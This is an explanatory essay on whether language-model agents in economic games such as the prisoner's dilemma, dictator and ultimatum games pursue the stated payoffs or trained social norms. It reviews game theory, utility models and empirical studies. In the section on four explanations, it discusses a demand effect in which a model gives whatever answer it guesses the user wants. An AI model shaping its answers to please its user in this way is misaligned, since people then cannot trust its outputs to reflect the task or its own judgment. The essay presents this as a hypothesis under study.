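# Do language-model agents pursue the payoffs in the prompt or the social norms they were trained on?

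## Games, payoffs and language-model players

Economists use small games, played for points or money, to study how people weigh their own gain against other people's. Researchers now have language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 such games. In one, two players each pick J or F. If both pick J, each gets 3 points, and if both pick F, each gets 1. If they differ, the player who picked F gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The game lasts ten rounds, and the prompt (the text that a model receives) includes that number from the start.

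In round ten, nobody can retaliate any more, and F earns more than J whatever the opponent does. Across this and the other ten-round cooperation games in the set, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in about 57% of final rounds. Against an opponent who also picks J, cooperating earns 3 points instead of 5. A model might do this because it gives weight to the opponent's points, because cooperating is considered decent, because it misread the rules, or because it is producing the answer the prompt's author seems to want. Distinguishing these explanations takes a little game theory and some idea of what people do in the same position.

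### Some game theory

In economics, a game consists of players, the actions available to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The stated payoffs are the points that a prompt assigns. A player may or may not care about those points, and economists use the word "utility" for what the player does care about. A strategy is a full plan of what to do in every situation that could arise in the game, and a best response is the strategy that gives the highest payoff given what the others do. An action is dominated if some other action gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. In a single round of the game above, J is dominated because F earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player chooses J, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player chooses F.

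In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. When the game is played once, its only Nash equilibrium is for both players to pick F, even though both would earn more if both picked J.

Backward induction extends this reasoning to games with several steps by starting at the end. In round ten, a player who wants points picks F because there are no later rounds to affect. Both players can predict this, so nothing they do in round nine will change round ten. F is therefore the better choice in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one.

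The argument holds only if each player wants only points, believes that the other wants only points, and believes that the other believes it. Without those beliefs, cooperating early can earn more points. One of Affonso's fixed opponents was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 14 points (5 once, then 1 nine times) and constant cooperation earns 30. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32. So a model that cooperates in round three may just be trying to earn points. That explanation is ruled out only if the model cooperates in a known last round or in a one-shot game.

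In the human data behind *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), players cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% of the time when their partners changed.

### Five games and what people do in them

In the dictator game, only one player makes a choice. The dictator receives, for example, 100 tokens and decides how many, if any, to give to a recipient. Keeping all 100 maximizes the dictator's own payoff. According to Affonso's summary, people typically give away 20% to 30%.

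The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers a division of 100 tokens, and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. A responder who wants points should accept any positive offer, so a proposer who wants points should offer 1 and keep 99. Henrich (2000) applies the same logic to $20 divided in whole dollars, where the proposer should offer $1, keep $19 and expect the responder to accept. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that real proposers offered much more, 40% on average, and that responders still rejected 16% of offers. Rejections were rarer when the sum was larger and when the share offered was larger.

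In this game, a responder's rejections are better evidence of fairness than a proposer's offers. If a proposer expects the responder to refuse anything below 40, offering 40 is the best response, even for a purely selfish player. (That pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, though backward induction rules it out because a responder who wants points would accept 20 tokens once they were offered.) But a responder who rejects 20 tokens in a one-shot game gives them up and gets nothing in return. Gifts in the dictator game are also better evidence than a proposer's offers, because the recipient cannot refuse them.

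The J-and-F game is a prisoner's dilemma. A prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs: T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating with a defector. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions on them. The first, T > R > P > S, makes cooperation a dominated action. The second, 2R > T + S, ensures that mutual cooperation gives the pair the highest combined payoff. The J-and-F game's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 meet both conditions.

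A public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In one example, four players start with 10 tokens each, and every token put into a common pot pays half a token to each of the four. A player who contributes a token gets half of it back, while the group as a whole receives two. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 20. If one contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 25 and the others with 15. Each player therefore maximizes their own tokens by contributing nothing, but if everyone does this, everyone stays at 10. Human contributions average 37.7% of the starting tokens, according to a 2003 meta-analysis by Zelmer that Affonso cites, and they tend to fall over successive rounds.

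In the trust game an investor holds 10 tokens and sends any number of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples what the investor sends, and the trustee then decides how much to return. If the investor sends all 10 and the trustee returns half of the resulting 30, both finish with 15. But a trustee who cares only about tokens returns nothing, and an investor who foresees this sends nothing. People send about half their tokens and return about 37% of the tripled sum, according to a 2011 meta-analysis by Johnson and Mislin that Affonso cites. At those rates an investor who sends 5 tokens gets roughly 5.5 back and so about breaks even.

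The usual human benchmark for one-shot prisoner's dilemmas is 37% cooperation, a figure Affonso attributes to Mengel's (2018) *Risk and Temptation*, a meta-study of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. The benchmark is rough, because Gächter and colleagues re-examined Mengel's 73 games played once or with randomly changing partners and found that only 36 met both conditions for a proper dilemma. In their own two main experiments, cooperation ranged from 28% to 64%, depending on the payoffs and the players, and it reached 77% in one game of a smaller preliminary experiment. The most consistent influence on cooperation was how much more mutual cooperation paid than mutual defection.

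One of the eight games in the main experiments, with payoffs of 800, 500, 200 and 20, has incentives close to those in Affonso's prompt. University students cooperated in it 38% of the time. Online workers who played all eight games cooperated in it 40% of the time, and those who played only this one did so 53% of the time. A model that cooperates in half of its one-shot games is well above the standard figure but roughly level with that last group. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses a range of 20% to 50% instead of a single number, which seems wiser. People cooperate less in the last round of a repeated dilemma, typically 10% to 20% of the time by Affonso's account.

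### How a language model becomes a player

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text, and computing again. To use the model as a player, a researcher needs a way to describe the game in words and a way to read a move from the model's reply.

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) described the procedure that Affonso later followed. They wrote the payoff table in plain sentences, added a record of the rounds so far, and ended by asking which option the player chooses. They sent a prompt like this to each of two models and took a single token from each as its move. A program then calculated the scores, added the moves and scores to the record, and sent the next prompt. The options had neutral names so that a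 word like "cooperate" could not influence the answer. Affonso also picked the two letters that named the options at random for each trial and shuffled their order in each round.

A language model's reply to a game prompt does not always contain a valid move. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) measured how often it does from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Suppose a model gives J a probability of 0.54 and F a probability of 0.36. Their sum, 0.9, is what Aher and colleagues call the validity rate, and dividing 0.54 by it gives a 60% chance of J among valid answers. The remaining 0.1 goes to text that is not a valid move. They reworded their prompts until the validity rate was close to 1, and only then ran the experiment. When researchers let the model answer freely, the share of replies without a clear move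 can be large. The review *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024) describes a one-shot dilemma in which about 28% of a model's responses gave no clear answer. A cooperation rate that excludes such replies describes only the cases in which the model gave a clear answer.

Researchers pay human players to give them a reason to want the points. When Gächter and colleagues ran their dilemmas with students, they drew one game at random and paid out its result, and the students earned £4.79 on average. A language model receives no money, and its points appear only as text in the next prompt. A one-shot game has no next prompt, so the model is never shown the score.

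The kind of model also matters. A base model is trained only to predict text, so when given the rules of a game it continues the document, perhaps as a write-up of a human experiment would continue. Aher and colleagues used this deliberately, with prompts in which a named person such as Ms. Olson takes part in a study and the model fills in what she did. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, human judgments of which answers are better, or other rewards. This can change how a model behaves in an experiment. Aher and colleagues suspected it had done so when newer models, asked to play ordinary people guessing the melting point of aluminium, mostly gave the exact answer. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Affonso allowed such models up to 16,384 tokens per reply, while Akata and colleagues allowed only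 one token, which leaves no room to work through a payoff table.

### Four explanations for the same move

The simplest hypothesis is that a model pursues its own points. Such a model would defect in one-shot dilemmas and last rounds, keep everything as dictator, and cooperate only where cooperation seems likely to earn it more points. These choices are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they seem, because textbooks present the prisoner's dilemma along with its solution, and a model could reproduce that solution without pursuing anything. Aher and colleagues were concerned enough about this kind of contamination to write new variations for three of their four experiments.

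A model that gives up points to cooperate may instead have a social preference, meaning that its ranking of outcomes depends on the other player's payoff as well as its own. Or it may follow a norm and choose J because cooperating is the proper thing to do. Both explanations predict the same move in the opening example, but their predictions should differ when the payoffs change. One of Affonso's variants raises the temptation from 5 points to 7, which gives more reason to defect to a player who weighs its own points against the opponent's, but not to one who follows a norm.

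A model can misunderstand a game in several ways. It may misread the payoffs, mistake a one-shot game for a repeated one, or know every rule but fail to reason ahead to the last round. Affonso grants that his design cannot separate this last failure from a settled disposition to cooperate. With people, experimenters use comprehension checks. Gächter and colleagues required participants to answer eight questions about the payoffs correctly before choosing, and many still cooperated. In Capraro (2018), people who had passed four such questions made 10,951 one-shot choices, nearly half of them cooperative. So humans, at least, still cooperate when they understand the rules. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) applies a similar check to models, keeping the questions out of the prompts used for play so that their wording cannot influence the moves. A correct answer does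 not show that the model used what it knew when it chose.

The remaining explanation is a guess at what the user wants. Psychologists and economists call it a demand effect when subjects change their behavior to suit what they think the experimenter is after. Gächter and colleagues had this worry about their own first study, in which each person played eight dilemmas and only the payoffs changed, a fairly broad hint that the payoffs were supposed to matter. There, a higher temptation reduced cooperation. In a second study each person played a single game, and the effect of temptation was no longer detectable. (Learning over the eight games could also account for it.)

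Language models trained to be helpful to the user are obvious candidates for the same effect, and a bare prompt about J, F and points gives them little evidence of what the user wants. The helpful answer is F if the model takes the prompt for a game theory homework problem, and J if it takes it for a test of character. Because this explanation fits either move, counting moves can't test it. An experimenter has to change what the model can infer about the user while keeping the payoffs the same.

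## When stated payoffs are, and are not, a player's utilities

Experimenters who pay people for points are trying to control what those people want. The economist Vernon Smith called this method induced value. *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976) starts from the premise that the behavior of suitably motivated people in a laboratory can help test theories about whole economies. In a later chapter, Smith describes a buyer who acquires q units of a "commodity" and can then claim R(q) units of money from the experimenter, less any costs. The commodity has no value in itself, so without the right to the money, the buyer would have no more reason to acquire it than an investor would have to buy Chrysler shares that carried no claim on the company's earnings or assets.

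The method works even if the experimenter doesn't know how much a subject values money. Suppose holding x units of one token and y of another pays M(x, y), and the subject's utility is u(M), which rises with money. The rate at which the subject will trade one token for the other is the ratio of their marginal utilities, (u′ · ∂M/∂x) / (u′ · ∂M/∂y). The u′ cancels, leaving a ratio of money amounts that the experimenter chose. A millionaire and a student should therefore trade the tokens at the same rate if both want more money and care about nothing else in the experiment.

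### Inducing value without paying

In 1982 Smith set out the conditions under which rewards give subjects the preferences an experimenter intends. Subjects must always prefer more of the reward to less. The reward must also depend on what they do, in a way they understand, which Smith called saliency. A fee for showing up is not salient, because everyone gets it whatever they do. The reward must be large enough to outweigh whatever else subjects care about, such as the effort of thinking. Smith called this dominance, which is unrelated to dominated actions. Finally, subjects should know only their own payoffs, so that they can't try to help or harm others. Prisoner's dilemma experiments deliberately break this last condition, because players need to see both sets of payoffs.

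An unpaid model meets about half of the saliency condition. The prompt states how moves turn into points, and the model may interpret this correctly, but the points can't be exchanged for anything. Dominance fails more clearly, because writing 5,000 instead of 5 in the payoff table doesn't give the model a larger reward. A preference for more over less can't be assumed, because the experiment was partly meant to find out whether a model ranks 5 points above 3.

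The closest thing a model has to a human subject's pay is the reward in reinforcement learning, which is used to adjust its parameters during training. The points in a researcher's prompt don't change the parameters. A model may still try to earn them because training taught it to score well on tasks that have scores, but the experimenter would have no control over the strength of that habit.

Models seem to respond to some incentives in prompts more than others. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes incentives that the prompt merely announces from those built into the task's reward structure, for example by subtracting an expected penalty. The announced incentives appeared to have no effect. The model receives no money in either case, so pay cannot explain the difference. A payoff table determines the score, so it belongs with the built-in incentives, and there is some reason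 to expect models to respond to it. Researchers can also replace points with outcomes that a model has ranked highly elsewhere, such as lives saved, and test whether it works harder for them, as *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) does.

### Does cooperation refute game theory?

Even when real money is at stake, people cooperate in one-shot dilemmas and reject positive offers, and economists have long disagreed about what this shows. *Testing game theory* (Weibull, working paper 2000, book chapter 2004) argues that it usually shows less than experimenters claim. An experimenter controls the rules and the material consequences, which Weibull calls a game protocol. A game also includes the players' preferences, which experimenters had mostly assumed.

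Weibull's example is a small ultimatum game. The proposer can offer an equal split, which ends the game, or a 90/10 split, which the responder can accept or reject. The textbook prediction is that the proposer offers 90/10 and the responder accepts. This assumes that the responder prefers 10% to nothing and acts on that preference, that the proposer believes both of these things, and that the proposer prefers 90% to 50% and acts on that preference. If proposers offer the equal split instead, at least one of these five assumptions is false, but we can't tell which from the result alone.

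The protocol has three possible endings. Each player can rank them in six ways without ties, so the protocol is compatible with 36 different games. Suppose the responder likes the equal split best and would rather both got nothing than accept 10%. A proposer who knows this and wants money should offer the equal split. Backward induction then predicts the behavior that experimenters had taken as evidence against it. By the same reasoning, if Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates in the final round, then it doesn't want only points, doesn't understand the game, or doesn't act on what it wants, but the cooperation alone doesn't show which.

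*The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) reconstructs an argument by the economist Ken Binmore. Binmore asks what a player would do if they knew the other player had cooperated, and what they would do if they knew the other had defected. If the player would defect in both cases, the theorist assigns defection the larger payoff in each. On this view, payoffs record a player's choices, so defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is a matter of consistency. A player who cooperates was not in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the experimenter's payoff table described one.

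Amartya Sen argued that people sometimes act out of sympathy, because another person's welfare affects their own, and sometimes out of commitment, against their own welfare. Binmore answers that the theorist should write both motives into the payoffs before analyzing the game, but how to do this is not always obvious. In one of Sen's examples, a polite guest takes an apple when the bowl holds two but leaves the last one. If the outcomes are "apple" and "no apple", the guest's preference reverses. To make the preferences consistent, the theorist must count taking the last apple as a different outcome from taking one of two.

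Lehtinen agrees with Binmore that a cooperator's real preferences cannot be those of a prisoner's dilemma, but denies that choices in a game can define its payoffs. Players choose between strategies and never directly between outcomes such as mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Lehtinen argues that asking what a player would do if they already knew the other's move changes the game, because neither player has that information in the original.

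Lehtinen also borrows the philosopher Daniel Hausman's distinction between the view that choices define preferences and the view that they are only evidence about them. If choices define preferences, a language model that misreads the payoff table and picks J has revealed a preference for J, and calling the choice a mistake makes no sense. If choices are only evidence, a mistake is a competing explanation that an experimenter can test. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend a strong version of the evidential view, on which preferences are real phenomena that explain behavior, much as electrons are in physics.

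Guala (2006), in *Has game theory been refuted?*, argues that cooperation in ordinary dilemmas did not refute the theory, but that the theory is not a tautology either, and that later experiments did refute it because no refinement of preferences could account for all their results. Refining preferences can be difficult. In experiments Weibull cites, responders' willingness to reject an uneven offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered. The money at stake for the responder was the same, so a utility over money cannot explain the change. Weibull accounts for it by defining preferences separately for each protocol, where a protocol includes the offers that nobody made. But preferences measured in one protocol may then not predict behavior in another.

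### Three utilities that differ from the points

Economists usually start with something more restrictive. Let x_i be a player's own points and x_j the other player's. The best-known alternative to pure self-interest is inequity aversion, from Fehr and Schmidt (1999):

U = x_i − α·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β·max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Here α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β how much the player dislikes being ahead. A responder who accepts 20 tokens out of 100 ends up 60 behind the proposer, for a utility of 20 − 60α. Rejecting gives 0, so the responder rejects if α is above 1/3, regardless of β. In the dictator game, only β matters. Each token given away lowers the dictator's payoff by one and narrows the gap by two, so a dictator keeps giving until the split is equal if β is above 1/2.

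Rejecting a low offer is therefore a doubtful sign of fairness in the generous sense. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, call a positive α "spite", because a player who is behind then gains utility when the other loses points. In their analysis, spite is necessary and sufficient for rejecting positive offers. They use parameters estimated from an earlier human experiment to predict two types of people who reject, one who gives nothing as dictator and one who gives a substantial share.

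A simpler social preference puts a constant weight on the other player's points:

U = x_i + w·x_j

A player with w = 1 maximizes the total payoff, and a player with a negative w will give up some of its own payoff to reduce the other player's. The size of the gap between their payoffs has no effect.

Norm-following needs a term for the action itself. In its simplest form, the player loses a fixed amount k for breaking the norm:

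U = x_i − k if the action breaks the norm, and U = x_i otherwise

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, present a graded version, in which the cost is γ(c_i − c*)² when a player's cooperation c_i falls short of the norm c*. With only two actions, a player can fall short by only one amount, so the graded cost becomes a fixed k. Citing the economists Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov, they explain gifts in the dictator game the same way, with a cost that depends on how inclined a person is to follow rules and how far the gift falls short of an equal split. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, whether people follow a social norm also depends on whether they believe that enough others follow it and expect them to do the same.

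### The dilemma worked through

In the J-and-F game, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. If an inequity-averse player is sure the other will pick J, picking J gives both players 3 points, so its utility is 3. Picking F gives the player 5 points and the other 0, so its utility is 5 − 5β. J is therefore better if β is above 0.4. If the player is sure the other will pick F, picking J gives the player 0 points and the other 5, so its utility is −5α. Picking F gives both players 1 point, so its utility is 1, and F is better for any α of zero or more. The same arithmetic gives the thresholds for the other utilities.

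| What the player cares about | Picks J if sure the other picks J | Picks J if sure the other picks F |
|---|---|---|
| Own points only | never | never |
| Inequity aversion | β above 0.4 | never |
| Weight w on the other's points | w above 2/3 | w above 1/4 |
| Fixed cost k for picking F | k above 2 | k above 1 |

If both players are inequity-averse with β above 0.4, the game has two equilibria, mutual J and mutual F, so each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With α and β both at 0.6, J is better only if the player puts the probability that the other will choose J above 80%. A model that defects in a one-shot dilemma may therefore be fairly averse to inequality but assign too low a probability to its opponent cooperating.

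If k is above 2, cooperation (J) is the dominant action, so a player's expectations about the other's move don't matter. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe model morality differently, as a weight κ on what a player would earn if the other copied its strategy. Each player earns 3 if both choose J and 1 if both choose F. Without inequity aversion, a κ above 1/2 makes J the better choice against either move.

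Now let one player move first and show the other the result. A second mover who has just seen F and still picks J can't be acting on inequity aversion, since this leaves it with 0 points against 5. A player with a norm cost above 2 picks J anyway. One such choice is thus more informative than many rounds of mutual cooperation, which both motives predict. (It resembles Binmore's question about what a player would do on learning the other's move, except that here the player really does learn it.)

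A second mover who picks J after F gives up 1 point and gives the other player 4, so a modest weight on the other's points also explains the choice. To rule this out, an experimenter can lower the first mover's payoff in that outcome from 5 to 2. J then gives the other player only 1 extra point, so a player with a constant weight w on the other's points needs a w above 1 to pick it, while a player with a norm cost k still needs only a k above 1. The norm may also be conditional, as Bicchieri's account suggests. If the norm is to cooperate with people who cooperate, a norm-follower will answer F with F, as an inequity-averse player would.

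When Affonso raised the temptation payoff from 5 points to 7, the gain from defecting on a cooperator rose from 2 to 4. A player with a fixed norm penalty of k = 3 would cooperate in the original game and defect in the new one. So a model that starts defecting when the temptation rises may still be following a norm that a large enough gain can outweigh.

### When the description matters

Under every utility function so far, a player makes the same choice however the experimenter words the instructions, but people's choices change with the wording. In *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) review seven regularities in human play and find that preferences over monetary outcomes explain only three of them well: giving in the dictator game, rejecting low offers, and cooperating in one-shot dilemmas. The other four include telling the truth at a cost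 and reacting to options the player doesn't take.

In a dictator game, List (2007) gave dictators $10 and recipients $5, and let the dictators pass on up to $5. About 70% gave something, with a peak at $2.50. List then added the option of taking $1 from the recipient. Only 20% took it, but the peak at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice became giving nothing. Some people preferred giving to keeping only when they couldn't take. A utility that depends only on the two players' money can't produce that reversal, because giving and keeping led to the same amounts in both versions.

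Wording can change behavior even when the options stay the same. People cooperate at different rates when a dilemma is called the "community game" rather than the "Wall Street game", and when the moves are labeled "I cooperate" and "I cheat" rather than A and B. They reject ultimatum offers more often when the button is labeled "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it is labeled "reducing the proposer's payoff". Not every such finding is solid, since experiments that reframed giving as taking produced conflicting results. Still, Capraro and colleagues conclude that utility should depend partly on the language that describes people's choices, especially when the words activate moral concerns.

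This matters even more for a language model, whose only information about the game is its description. Even when the moves are called J and F, the prompt still contains the words "player", "points" and "game", each with its own associations.

### What would count as a model's utilities

One answer is that the points become utilities once the prompt tells the model to maximize them. The instruction then does what money does in Smith's method. This is convenient and suits much of what people want from agents, since an employee told to get the lowest price need not care about the price personally. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, treat stated payoffs as utilities and have six models play four social dilemmas. Without any added mechanism for sustaining cooperation, all six defected throughout the one-shot games. In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited self-interest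 and equilibrium play, which Tewolde and colleagues take as evidence that models with selfish instructions understand the strategy.

In the *CoopEval* dilemma, each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. A player whose weight on the other's points, w, is above 1/2, or whose norm cost is above 1, would always cooperate, so uniform defection rules out both for those prompts. It doesn't rule out inequity aversion in a player who expects defection. Nor does it show that the points would be the model's utilities without the instruction to maximize them, because that instruction may lower the model's norm cost. How far such an instruction shifts play is an empirical question.

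Another answer, in Binmore's spirit, is that a model's utilities are whatever its choices reveal. A researcher can then fit α, β, w or k to a model's moves without deciding whether it wants anything. The standard objection is that such a utility can fit anything, which is true for a single choice. If a model picks J against a known cooperator, β = 0.5, w = 0.7 and k = 2.5 all fit. If utility may also depend on wording and on options nobody took, some utility will fit any set of choices, including errors. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku played a dilemma in Vietnamese with penalties a tenth of their usual size. It apparently misread the units and maximized its penalties, so a utility fitted to those moves would describe a player that prefers larger penalties.

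A fitted utility has to predict choices in games that weren't used to fit it. A second mover with k = 2.5 picks J after seeing F, but one with β = 0.5 doesn't, so one more game can prove either value wrong. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, ran a test of this kind with three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models played a public goods game, a game in which players contribute to avert a collective loss, and a game in which they harvest a shared resource. The prompt disclosed the rule each scripted partner followed, so wrong guesses about the partner could explain less of the models' behavior.

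Abels and colleagues fitted a utility function with weights on a model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between them and an environmental outcome. They estimated these weights together with several ways of falling short of the best choice, including looking only one round ahead, repeating the last move and choosing at random. Otherwise, a model that contributed little because it was short-sighted would have looked selfish. They also gave the models 15 separate choice tasks of the kind economists use to measure preferences directly.

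The results support the reply only in part. Models fitted in one game kept some predictive value in the others, which we wouldn't expect if they merely redescribed past choices. But the direct choice tasks predicted behavior in the games poorly. In those tasks, language models without an assigned persona valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own, while in the games they gave it almost no weight. Even in final rounds, where planning ahead is irrelevant, they earned more for themselves than their answers had implied. Abels and colleagues also transferred the fitted decision-making quirks between games along with the preferences, so the successful predictions are evidence for the two combined, and only indirectly for the fitted utility.

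A skeptic can take the mismatch as a sign that a model has no stable utility, only responses to text, and other evidence supports this view. The 2025 study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku pursued penalties also found that models often reversed their behavior in the same dilemma when the prompt changed from English to Vietnamese. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) tested models in scenarios where the payoffs favored overusing a common resource, and varied whether the prompt showed the payoffs and whether it assigned personas. In three of the four conditions, more than 99% of the Qwen models' games ended in the cooperative outcome. In the fourth, with visible payoffs and no personas, 39.6% of outcomes for the 7B model and 88.6% for the 32B model shifted to the overuse that the payoffs favored. The other models never pursued the payoffs to any substantial degree.

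But sensitivity to text alone can't show that models lack preferences, because it would also show that Capraro and colleagues' human subjects had none. There is also some evidence that models represent incentives internally. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting two Qwen2.5 models' internal activity along a direction associated with incentives shifted their play selectively, although a Llama model showed no clear effect of this kind. A model could use such a direction to pursue a stable utility, or just to work out which answer a given prompt calls for.

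The skeptical view is also hard to test until its defenders say which features of the text matter. Varying the payoffs and the wording separately would help. If k stays near 2.5 across new payoff tables but changes when the moves are renamed, the model has something like the language-based preferences that Capraro and colleagues describe. If k changes with every new table while the wording stays fixed, a utility with a fixed norm cost is the wrong one, and if every other candidate utility fails in the same way, the skeptic has the better case.

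## Dictator and ultimatum games

The simplest games for estimating a model's utilities are those in which one player divides a sum of money with another. Gifts in the dictator game and rejections in the ultimatum game are clearer evidence of those utilities than ultimatum offers, because a proposer may make a generous offer either to be fair or to avoid rejection.

Having the same model play both dictator and proposer helps separate its willingness to share from its incentive to avoid rejection. If it gives 10% as dictator and offers 40% as proposer, the threat of rejection accounts for the difference. The offer should never be smaller than the gift. If a model most prefers to give 40% when nobody can refuse, offering less as proposer would lead to a division it likes less and raise the risk that both players get nothing. A model that offers less than it gives has misunderstood one of the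 games or has no stable preference over the outcomes.

### How researchers infer α and β

In the inequity-aversion formula, researchers estimate α, the dislike of being behind, from rejections. Take a pot of 1 and an offer s of less than half. A responder who accepts gets s and ends up 1 − 2s behind the proposer, for a utility of s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting gives 0. The researcher makes a range of offers and finds the share s* at which the responder switches from rejecting to accepting. At that point the two utilities are equal, so

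α = s* / (1 − 2s*)

A responder who switches at 30% has an α of 0.75, and one who switches at 40% has an α of 2.

Gifts provide less information about β, the dislike of being ahead. Up to half the pot, a dictator's utility is linear in the share given, so the dictator should give nothing if β is below 1/2 and exactly half if it is above. A gift of 30% fits only a β of exactly 1/2, where every gift up to half is equally good. To measure β, an experimenter can offer a series of choices between keeping $20 while the other player gets nothing and both players getting $x. Keeping the $20 is worth 20 − 20β, so a dictator who switches to the equal payment when x reaches 12 has a β of 0.4.

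*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) estimated α from responders' switching points and β from ultimatum proposers' offers. The β estimate may be misleading, because a selfish proposer who makes a generous offer to avoid rejection will appear to dislike being ahead.

Both estimates assume that the model read the payoffs correctly, treated imaginary dollars as worth having, and cared only about money and the gap between the players' payoffs. Ross and colleagues checked the first assumption by asking each model to calculate what both players would receive, and analyzed only the models that usually got it right. The last assumption is harder to check. A dictator who doesn't mind inequality, but would give up more than half the pot to avoid breaking a norm against unequal division, also gives half. The formula would still yield a β above 1/2.

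### Early results

The first experiments mostly found models that looked fair. In 2023, Aher and colleagues had models simulate people in ultimatum games. Brookins and DeBacker had models divide money as dictators and, according to Ma's *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (2024), found a tendency toward fairness. The models that Ross and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, generally accepted lower offers than people do, while their estimated β was at least roughly as high as people's. Llama 2 13B rejected every offer, which made its α enormous. Ma gave GPT-4o and nine open models random personas and found that they mostly gave either nothing or half. In the human data he used for comparison, 36% of dictators gave nothing, 17% gave half, 5% gave everything, and the rest gave amounts in between. The straight-line formula predicts gifts clustered at nothing and half, so these models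 fit it better than people do, but a stock answer of "half" would look the same. Some models also struggled with arithmetic. The amounts added up in 96% of trials for Llama 3.1 70B but in only 5% for Qwen2.5 7B.

### Near-equal splits and their estimated utilities

The fullest attempt to estimate utilities from such gifts is *What Do LLMs Want?*, by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve and Stanford. They tested ten models whose parameters anyone can download. Eight have between 7 and 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware, and the other two are larger Llama 4 models that appear in only some of the tests. None is nearly as capable as the strongest commercial systems.

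In one version of the dictator game, the recipient may reject the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot. Rejection can't hurt the dictator, so a player who wants money should offer nothing. Most models offered close to half under at least one wording of the game. The size of the pot made almost no difference to the offers. Gemma 3 was the exception among the smaller models and always offered zero.

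As a control, Cook and colleagues used a "pie game", in which one player divides the pot into two accounts and the other chooses an account. Even a selfish player should divide the pot equally, and all the smaller models nearly did. The control is most informative for Gemma 3, which clearly distinguished between the games: it split equally in the pie game but gave nothing in the other. OLMo 2 gave about half in both, which a model that always answers "half" would also do.

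The models' explanations also suggest that some of the near-equal splits may come from models misreading the dictator game as an ultimatum game. Phi 4 explained an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept such offers, and Gemma 3 explained a tiny offer by saying that the recipient would probably take something over nothing. Acceptance matters in an ultimatum game, but a dictator who keeps everything after a rejection has no reason to seek it.

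Offers also varied with the role the prompt gave the model. In a first-person prompt, the model divided the pot between itself and the user. A third-person prompt described Players A and B and told the model that it was Player A. Seven of the ten models gave Player B at least as much as they had given the user, which is evidence against the idea that models share mainly to please the user. When asked to advise Player A instead, Mistral Small 3.2 recommended giving about 6%, compared with the roughly 51% it had offered as Player A, and Llama 4 Scout went from about 45% to 1%. But the advisory prompt also reminded the model that Player A's objective was to get as many points as possible, so the reminder, rather than the role, may have lowered the offers. Mistral v0.3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 recommended giving roughly half even with the reminder.

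To estimate α and β from dictator offers alone, Cook and colleagues assumed that choices are noisy. An offer of p has the value

v(p) = (1 − p) − β·max(1 − 2p, 0) − α·max(2p − 1, 0)

and the model chooses it with a probability proportional to exp(v(p)/λ), where a larger λ means more random choices. They divided the possible offers into tenths of the pot and searched for the α, β and λ that made the observed offers most likely. (Their paper uses the letters α and β the other way round.) Converted from logarithms, their estimates of β run from about 1.5 to 3.7 for eight models, with Llama 4 Maverick far lower at 0.17. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers never varied. Their estimates of α run from about 1.1 to 3.3. The human averages they cite are 0.42 and 0.49, so they conclude that nearly all the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

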